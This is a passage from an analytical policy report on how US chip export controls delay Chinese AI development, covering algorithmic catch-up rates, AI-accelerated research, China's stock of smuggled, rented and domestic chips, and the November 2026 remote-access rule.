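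Progress shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last, or about 3.5 a year. The yearly figure is unreliable because progress was not steady. The estimate for the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, is as high as the estimate for the last, so the whole gain came by the middle period.

Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers used to reach the same score, perhaps because of better data, more skilled engineers or distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies also have private advantages. DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, but the same regression implies that Alibaba's Qwen models were about 7 times as efficient and the start-up 01.AI 23 times. The factors for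 OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9, but these rely on rough outside estimates of their compute. Within companies, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

The same data can produce very different catch-up rates, depending on which developers are counted. Among major developers, the least compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 7-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold over the same period, or nearly 90-fold a year. Including more models adds more extreme cases, some of which are probably lucky or narrowly specialised, so the 7-fold rate is closer to what a government could expect a serious Chinese lab to repeat.

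Mertens and colleagues also find that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Kaplan, by contrast, stated in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The Rosetta Stone estimates lie in between. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and better algorithms would have added about 0.3 of that with compute held constant.

The disagreement comes partly from covering different models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, and their data end in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning. When they added ten reasoning models, compute mattered less at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. They also had to rely on outside estimates of how much compute the leading companies used. Kaplan knows Anthropic's actual figures, and disclosed that most Claude models released in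 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically assumed. Overestimating a company's compute leads analysts to underestimate how much its algorithms contribute. But Mertens and colleagues got similar results without the most speculative estimates, and one company's experience may not apply to the whole industry. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

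### The price of a given score

Prices are a separate check, because companies publish them but rarely publish their training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what it costs to run a model on a benchmark by multiplying the price per unit of text by the amount the model reads and writes. Some earlier studies looked only at the price per unit and found that it fell by up to 1,000-fold a year. This overstates the savings, because newer models often write far more text to reach an answer.

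Between April 2024 and October 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the study looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer and which therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, the study attributed the remaining fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms.

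On a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This fits the idea that recent advances help most with difficult capabilities. MIRI's results don't show this pattern. Three of its highest score levels showed falls of only 2-fold to 11-fold, although each trend line was based on two or three models from a few weeks in 2025.

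These figures are for inference, so they cannot replace g in the delay formula. They help estimate how widely a denied state could use a capability once it has it. If algorithms continue to improve at this rate, a state whose chips can run 1,000 copies of a dangerous model today could run about 3,000 copies of an equally capable model on the same chips a year later.

### Which rate to use

| Question | Suitable evidence | Yearly factor |
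|---|---|---|
| How soon can a follower match an existing capability? | Cheapest model at each score (MIRI; Ho and colleagues' appendix) | 10 to 20 |
| How much do better algorithms add at the frontier? | Frontier models on a common scale (Ho and colleagues) | about 6 |
| How much progress is shared across the field? | Comparison of developers (Mertens and colleagues) | about 3.5 |
| How fast does it get cheaper to run a model of given ability? | Cost of taking a benchmark (*The Price of Progress*) | 5 to 10 |

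The most defensible single value of g for estimating the delay is about 10. It is the median from Ho and colleagues' appendix and a little below Shah's forecast, which he expected to be too high. With R = 10 and h = 2, as in the earlier example, the delay is about nine months. With MIRI's forecast of g = 20, it is seven to eight months. MIRI's 80% range runs from g = 2, which gives a delay of 20 months, to g = 200, which gives less than five.

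A lower g is appropriate when the follower has less to copy. Before any lab has reached a capability, nobody can train on the outputs of a model that has it or learn from the leader which approach works, so the frontier rate of about 6 is a better guide. If American labs kept their private methods secret and Chinese labs found no equivalents, g might be closer to the shared rate of 3.5, and the delay would grow from nine months to about 14. This is unlikely because Chinese models are already efficient. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, was among the models that had reached their score with the least compute.

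The rate may also be rising. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up began at about the time reasoning models appeared. AI now does some of the research as well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company with faster researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments. Even if g doubled from 10 to 20, the nine-month delay would shrink by less than two months.

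## Do chip controls also slow the discovery of better algorithms?

Researchers test new training methods by running experiments on the same kinds of chips that train finished models. If a chip shortage leads to fewer experiments, controls lower the denied state's catch-up rate (g) as well as its compute, and the delay is longer than the formula gives.

Slower discovery of better algorithms can add substantially to the delay. Suppose a capability needs 100 times the compute the state has today, controls cut that compute to a tenth, and what remains doubles each year. At g = 10, the controls delay the capability by nine months. If the shortage of chips also lowers g to 5, the delay is almost 18 months. How far g falls depends on how many chips the experiments need and on how many methods the state has to discover for itself, since its labs can copy whatever others publish.

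### What past innovations cost

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much compute earlier algorithmic discoveries took. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that developers had used, drawing on the technical reports for two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and for their predecessors. He then found the paper that introduced each innovation and estimated how many operations its experiments took and how much hardware the researchers had.

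Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Eight of these nine rearrange a calculation so that it runs faster or across more chips without changing the mathematical result, so checking them doesn't require training a whole model. They can still need a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing one method of splitting a model across GPUs took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

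Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, and so would capping each innovation at the number of operations used to train GPT-2. Export controls leave China with far more than eight H100s, and Barnett thinks rival states already have enough hardware for the kind of research he catalogued.

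The result for eight H100s is weaker than it looks, because 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure, including ten of the 12 that used the most computation (more than 10²² operations each). One of those ten is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed to reduce the memory a model needs while running. Its experiments used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, which would take eight H100s more than seven months even at full theoretical speed. Barnett points out that researchers can run their hardware for longer, so a lab limited to eight H100s could still have made the discovery, but later.

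The catalogue also leaves out failed experiments and early explorations that were never published, which can use a great deal of compute. OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on the final training runs of released models, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar ratios for Chinese companies. Barnett also did not count later work that tested an innovation in larger models, although some methods show their full value only at large scale. He did not cover reinforcement learning or the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

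Experiments are also using more compute. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, more than a quarter of the estimated compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Barnett accepts that a cap at these levels might slow progress. A state whose compute only doubles each year would have enough for about a fifth fewer such innovations each year than the year before. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier if compute is short.

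Barnett's catalogue gives a rough idea of how much a Chinese lab can copy. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, and Barnett thinks the list overstates a company's own share because developers tend to cite themselves. Of the other 12, one came from another Chinese company and 11 came from outside China, where the controls do not slow research.

### A model in which algorithms depend on compute

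Whitfill and colleagues assume a much tighter link between chips and ideas. In their model of a compute slowdown, the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A:

Y = F(AC)

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, which requires A^β to grow exactly as fast as E^λ. In the long run, therefore,

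growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

With a constant amount of experimental compute, a lab would improve its algorithms more and more slowly. It has to keep adding chips to improve them at a steady rate.

The growth rate of task length is s times the sum of the growth rates of C and A, where s measures how strongly task length responds to compute. If a lab always splits its compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, the growth rates of C and A are both proportional to the growth rate of its total compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of task length, as long as s is constant.

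To check whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their training methods, so differences in task length should come from compute alone. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, a single value of s explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for models with a poor balance of size and training data. But they inferred the Qwen models' task lengths from other benchmarks, and the largest models gained somewhat less from additional compute than the smaller ones. When they allowed for these smaller gains, the delays became longer, with one-week tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

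The comparison supports the equation for task length but provides no evidence for the equation for algorithms. Each family's training methods were fixed, so comparing the two doesn't show whether researchers with fewer chips would have found those methods more slowly.

That assumption strongly affects the forecast that one-month tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which would mean that almost half of any slowdown comes from slower algorithms. If algorithms instead kept improving at their old rate, halving the growth rate of compute would reduce the growth rate of task length by about a quarter.

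For a state that had to discover every method on its own chips, these equations imply a very long delay. Everything in the model depends on how compute grows over time, so a state with R times less compute eventually follows the same path as before, only later. The delay is the time it takes to grow its compute R-fold:

delay = ln R / ln h

With R = 10 and h = 2, the delay is 40 months, compared with nine months if g stays at 10. The delay would be that long only for capabilities far enough in the future for the slowdown in research to have taken effect. A lab that took 12 of 17 methods from other developers is not nearly that isolated.

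Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the equation for algorithms, but it made little difference. Halving the growth rate of compute then reduced the growth rate of task length by 45% instead of 50%. They did not include AI systems that do research, and their model explicitly rules out AI continuing to accelerate its own development without more compute.

### When AI does some of the research

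By late 2026, it had become hard to justify leaving out research done by AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

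This is some evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress speeds up only if compute grows faster. But METR excluded only training compute as the cause. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably ran more experiments as well, using a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

If AI makes Anthropic's researchers several times as productive and Anthropic increases its experimental compute by the same factor, the additional compute accounts for 45% of the gain, and AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to 44%. This assumes that Anthropic could get that much more compute without paying much more per chip, which may not be true when chips are scarce. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress.

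Even if AI caused nearly all of the acceleration, experiments still needed chips. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much more productive researchers must have become. Since capabilities also depend on training compute, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and the lab has no additional compute for experiments, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Under the same assumptions, ten times as much labour speeds up the search for better algorithms only about threefold.

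By the same reasoning, a lab with a tenth of the experimental compute could make up for it with ten times as much research labour. A Chinese lab might hope to get that labour from AI, but AI researchers also run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues list the compute for running them as a possible bottleneck, separate from experimental compute. A lab short of chips has to divide them among training, experiments, AI researchers and paying customers. Automation could therefore make chip controls more effective. With Tadepalli's exponents, a lab that keeps its human researchers but has only a tenth of the experimental compute makes progress 2.8 times more slowly. If AI did all the research and the lab could also run only a tenth as many AI researchers, progress would be ten times slower.

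AI labour is most likely to replace compute where checking results takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in tasks such as making inference more efficient than in designing new architectures, which researchers have to test by training models. Some of the easily checked gains have a low limit. For example, if software already uses chips at half their potential, better software can at most double their output.

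Nobody knows how well labour can replace experimental compute in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this, but its results were inconclusive. In their analysis, AI would speed up its own development with no growth in human labour or compute if each additional point on the ECI made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising. At 9%, sustained acceleration still requires more people or more chips, but a state whose models reached the 15% threshold could improve its algorithms at an increasing rate even with a frozen chip stock.

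The estimate dates from September 2026, before METR published its findings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic can also buy chips far more freely than a Chinese company can, so the absence of a bottleneck at Anthropic is weak evidence that a lab under export controls would not face one.

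### How many months slower research adds

We can use Tadepalli's exponents to make a rough estimate of the additional delay for the capability that needs 100 times today's compute, with R = 10, h = 2 and a catch-up rate of 10 without controls. We assume that the state's own research slows by a factor of 2.8, while methods from abroad keep arriving as before.

| Share of algorithmic progress from the state's own research | g under controls | Delay |
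|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 months |
| 20% | 7.4 | 12 months |
| 50% | 4.8 | 18 months |
| All | 2.3 | 36 months |

Chinese developers produced six of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, which suggests a share of about 35%, although some innovations are worth much more than others. At 35%, the delay is 15 months, six months longer than if research did not slow down. The true delay is probably shorter, because many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed few chips and a lab can protect its most promising experiments by taking compute from other uses.

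If American labs kept more of their methods secret, a larger share of the denied state's algorithmic progress would come from its own research. Chip controls slow that research, so secrecy would make the controls more effective as well as causing a delay of its own.

### Has scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient?

Chip controls might also raise g by pushing researchers to look for methods that need less compute. Barnett considers this plausible under strict caps. DeepSeek seems to fit the idea, since it is short of chips and has developed several methods that save compute or memory.

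A chip shortage may give researchers a reason to look for efficient methods while making those methods harder to test. Four of DeepSeek's five innovations in the catalogue took between 9 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²³ operations each and were among the most compute-intensive of the 36. All five together took about a seventh of the estimated compute later used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek had enough chips to do this, but a lab with far fewer might not have found the same methods.

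Small groups can still make important discoveries. Academics developed seven of the 36 innovations, including FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central calculation in transformers. They developed it using hardware equal to fewer than three H100s. But academics had few chips long before export controls, and they contributed far fewer of the innovations than companies did.

In the comparison by Mertens and colleagues, Chinese developers did not consistently get more out of their compute than American ones, as they should have if scarcity made labs efficient. 01.AI was more efficient than OpenAI and Anthropic, but DeepSeek and Alibaba were less efficient, and Microsoft, which has plenty of chips, was more efficient than all of them. Chinese labs may also owe part of their efficiency to distillation.

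American companies also have strong reasons to save compute, because they spend billions of dollars on it and any saving lets them train a better model with the same chips. DeepSeek-V3 drew on an American company's method for training with less precise numbers, which need less memory and computing time. Chinese labs were already short of compute before October 2022, so their interest in efficiency may not have come from the controls.

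A lab with more chips can run every experiment that a lab with fewer can, and more. Scarcity can help only if it leads researchers to try good ideas they would otherwise have ignored. Even then, the benefit would have to be very large to matter much. In the example with a nine-month delay, raising g from 10 to 12 would shorten the delay to just under eight months. Scarcity would have to raise g to about 45 to eliminate the delay.

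## How much computing power is already beyond the controls?

When a new export rule takes effect, Chinese labs can still use the chips they bought lawfully, chips smuggled into the country and chips made in Chinese factories. Together these form the installed stock. The United States can more easily restrict chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because it can put pressure on the data centres' owners.

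The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The count mostly covers chips acquired by the end of 2025.

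| Where the chips came from | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

About 1.8 million of the total is therefore inside China. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

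### Lawful purchases and licensed sales

Lawful purchases are the best-documented part of the stock because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. In the two years before the October 2022 controls, Chinese customers bought roughly 198,000 A100s, equivalent to 62,000 H100s. About 86% of the computing power China has lawfully imported arrived after the controls began, mostly in chips that Nvidia designed to comply with them. The largest purchase was about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold until April 2025. They count as 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, but it has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference.

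The H200, which the Bureau of Industry and Security opened to case-by-case licensing in January 2026, could add much more computing power. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the exporter has to certify that US supply is sufficient, and an independent US laboratory has to test the chips. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total because nobody had confirmed them.

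Even a modest number of H200 chips would matter to a single lab. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calculates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as the American company xAI had in its Colossus 2 data centre in March 2026. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so these chips would increase the stock of computing power inside China by 15%.

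### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. One part of the estimate starts from indictments and news investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The other part multiplies the number of sellers in China by the quantity each one handles.

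The range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that investigators detect is uncertain. Epoch AI puts it between 10% and 80%. A single case can therefore change the result. When US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the total is now about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice Epoch AI's figure of 660,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. *No Red Flags* also finds at least $11 billion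 of suspicious shipments in trade statistics for 2026. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, that would buy another 620,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to Epoch AI's 660,000 also gives about 1.3 million.

Both conversions are rough, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. But if the 1.3 million figure is right, China's total rises from 2.8 million to about 3.7 million, not counting Chinese chips made in 2026.

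The Commerce Department tightened enforcement on 23 November 2026, when it added the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

### China's stock beside America's

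Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle then owned 71% of the world's AI compute, or about 14 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings alone at around 5 million. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, counts 16 million across a broader group of American cloud companies.

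American companies therefore owned five to six times as much compute as Chinese companies could use, or three to nine times across ChinaTalk's full range. American companies rent some of theirs to Chinese customers, so the gap in usable compute is a little smaller. Harithas's projection implied a ratio of only three, but Harithas counted every chip equally, regardless of speed. OpenAI alone had almost as much compute as there was inside China.

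### What the stock can train

Epoch AI estimates that a lab with one million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs of GPT-4's size at once. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a run of that larger size is a better test for current models. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and labs might achieve 40% of this in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months.

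Not every chip in China is suitable for such a run. ChinaTalk's figures give about 670,000 H100-equivalents, excluding the H20, AMD's equivalent of it and Chinese-made chips, whose real performance is uncertain. Most of these are used for other work. If companies use 70% of their compute to serve customers, the middle of Heim and Huang's range, about 200,000 remain for research and training. If only a tenth of that goes to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, about 20,000 remain. The table shows how many three-month runs each quantity could support at the same time, for runs of 10²⁶ operations and for runs of 3.8 × 10²⁴, the number DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took.

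| Chips available (H100-equivalents) | Runs of 10²⁶ operations | Runs of 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 670,000 (all suitable foreign chips) | 21 | about 550 |
| 200,000 (research and training) | 6 | about 160 |
| 20,000 (final runs only) | fewer than 1 | 16 |

Even on the last line, Chinese labs could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations about every five months. A government that wanted one model badly enough to divert chips from serving customers and from other research could reach the first line.

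A project using the chips already beyond the controls would still have to coordinate many owners, because no single company holds them all. But the chips may not need to be in one building. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together.

### How long the chips last

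ChinaTalk's count does not subtract chips that have stopped working, and failures are common in large clusters. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded a little over 200 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs or their memory. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year, but engineers can return many faulty chips to service. Permanent losses may be higher among smuggled chips, because Nvidia does not service them and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

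For a fixed capability, failures at this rate make little difference. If a state adds no chips and a fraction f of its stock fails each year, its compute shrinks by a factor of 1 − f while the requirement falls by a factor of g. The state keeps getting closer to the capability as long as

g × (1 − f) > 1.

Suppose the capability needs a run ten times as large as the largest that the stock can carry out today, and g is 10. If no chips fail, the state reaches the capability in 12 months. If 10% of the chips fail each year, it takes about two and a half weeks longer. Even if half of them fail each year, it takes only 17 months. At g = 3, a 10% failure rate adds almost three months to a wait of 25 months.

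The cost of electricity is unlikely to force a state to retire old chips either. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a run of 10²⁶ operations uses roughly 76 million kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $8 million. Older chips that needed three times as much electricity per operation would raise the bill to $23 million, which is still small for a state.

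Companies usually replace working chips because a data centre has a limited supply of power, and newer chips do more computation with it. A lab competing at the frontier would fall behind if it used that power on old chips. But old chips become more useful each year for reaching a fixed level of ability, as methods improve.

If all the A100s that China bought before the first country-wide controls in October 2022 still worked and one organisation controlled them, they could carry out almost two training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once in three months. Those runs would be larger than the ones used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. A lab would still need comparable methods and data to match those models. The estimate also depends on ChinaTalk's A100 figure, which ChinaTalk regards as one of the least certain in its count of lawful purchases.

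### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count. They are also the hardest to measure, because cloud companies do not publish how much compute they sell to Chinese customers. The May 2026 post estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Before the United States restricted rentals, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported a projection that they would grow from about 1 million in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

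US officials knew about the rentals and had long left them alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests they may have done so because the rentals showed them what Chinese companies were doing, earned money for American cloud providers and preserved leverage for later. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping the rentals in August 2026, after Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released its Kimi K3 model.

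The November 2026 licence requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies when a supplier knows that a foreign data centre will use its chips to provide significant compute to Chinese companies. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau decides applications case by case and exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

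The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need one if they meet reporting requirements.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that weights a chip's peak speed by the precision of its arithmetic, as Morrison Foerster explains. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit. An H100 has almost 16,000 points, so a Chinese company can rent about 760 of them at one site without triggering the requirement. That is far too few to compete at the frontier, but enough to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's in just under five months. At g = 10, a lab using the same chips a year later could train an equally capable model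 in about two weeks. A fixed limit on compute therefore does less each year to prevent a lab from reaching a given capability.

Data centres in the United States are a larger gap in the controls. The Carnegie Endowment notes that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so the Bureau has few tools to restrict remote use. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

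Suppliers became cautious before the Bureau had refused many licences. In early November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia later told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report that Nanos and colleagues cite. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7% in November, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

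The Bureau has been more lenient about chips already in place. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes May 2026 guidance on chips held outside China by companies with Chinese parents. The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using the chips they already had, at least until further notice.

### What losing the rentals would cost

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They also say a model from the Chinese company Z.AI was delayed, partly because of American measures against distillation.

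Moonshot expects that losing its rented chips would double the time it needs to develop a model. This casts doubt on ChinaTalk's assumption that Chinese companies cannot use rented chips for large training runs because the data centres are too far away. Distance should matter little, because the chips exchange most of their data with each other during training and the lab can send its instructions from anywhere.

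A company that does most of its work abroad could plausibly have its next model delayed by six months. At g = 10 and h = 2, that delay corresponds to a denial factor of about 4.5, or a loss of more than three-quarters of the company's compute. If every later interval between releases also lasts a year, the delay grows by another six months with each release.

The delay for China as a whole would be shorter. Removing all 1.03 million rented H100-equivalents from a total of 2.8 million gives R = 1.6 and a delay of just under two months. Moonshot's six-month delay would apply to the whole country only if no better-supplied Chinese lab could take its place and nobody gave Moonshot domestic chips.

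*Recursive Self-Denial*, a study that the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026, compares two scenarios for American policy. In the transactional scenario, the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent American compute but channels the business through large US cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the government restricts remote access, acts against smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium measures the result by dividing the compute installed in the United States by the compute available to Chinese firms.

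If the American total is about the same in both scenarios, dividing one ratio by the other shows how much less compute China has under strict enforcement. The last row of the table puts this factor into the delay formula, with g = 10 and h = 2.

| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
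| Additional delay from strict enforcement | 2 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The delays would be longer if g were lower or if the shortage also slowed Chinese research. At g = 3, the longest is eight months. These delays add to any delay the transactional policy itself causes.

Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two scenarios is more likely than either, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. The effect of even consistent enforcement would depend on what Chinese factories can make. Strict enforcement raises the 2030 ratio from 5 to 17 if Chinese production is weak, but strong production would bring it back down to 5.

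## How soon can domestic chip production replace what is denied?

Chinese-made chips provide about half of the computing power inside China, by ChinaTalk's count, but many of those chips contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, the best AI chip that the Chinese company Huawei made in 2025. Its processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Its memory came from South Korea. Huawei got the dies through a shell company and stockpiled most of the memory before the United States restricted it. Epoch AI expects the memory to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend mainly on Chinese suppliers and smugglers.

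### Lithography

Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls have kept all of them out of China. So Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced contract chipmaker, has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It can still print fine lines by exposing the same layer several times, but this slows production and raises costs. SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That density is comparable to that of TSMC's N6 process (Shilov 2026, *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*), but half that of the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects the twofold difference to last through 2030.

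The Netherlands has restricted some DUV machines since 2023, but SMIC bought many before then. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, written testimony to the US Congress, reported that by December 2024 SMIC had enough of them to process 85,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines. (A wafer is the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into dies.)

China has also started making its own DUV machines. A state-backed company in Shanghai aims to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*), while ASML makes 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). The leading Chinese design uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, according to Stanciuc (2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*), though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

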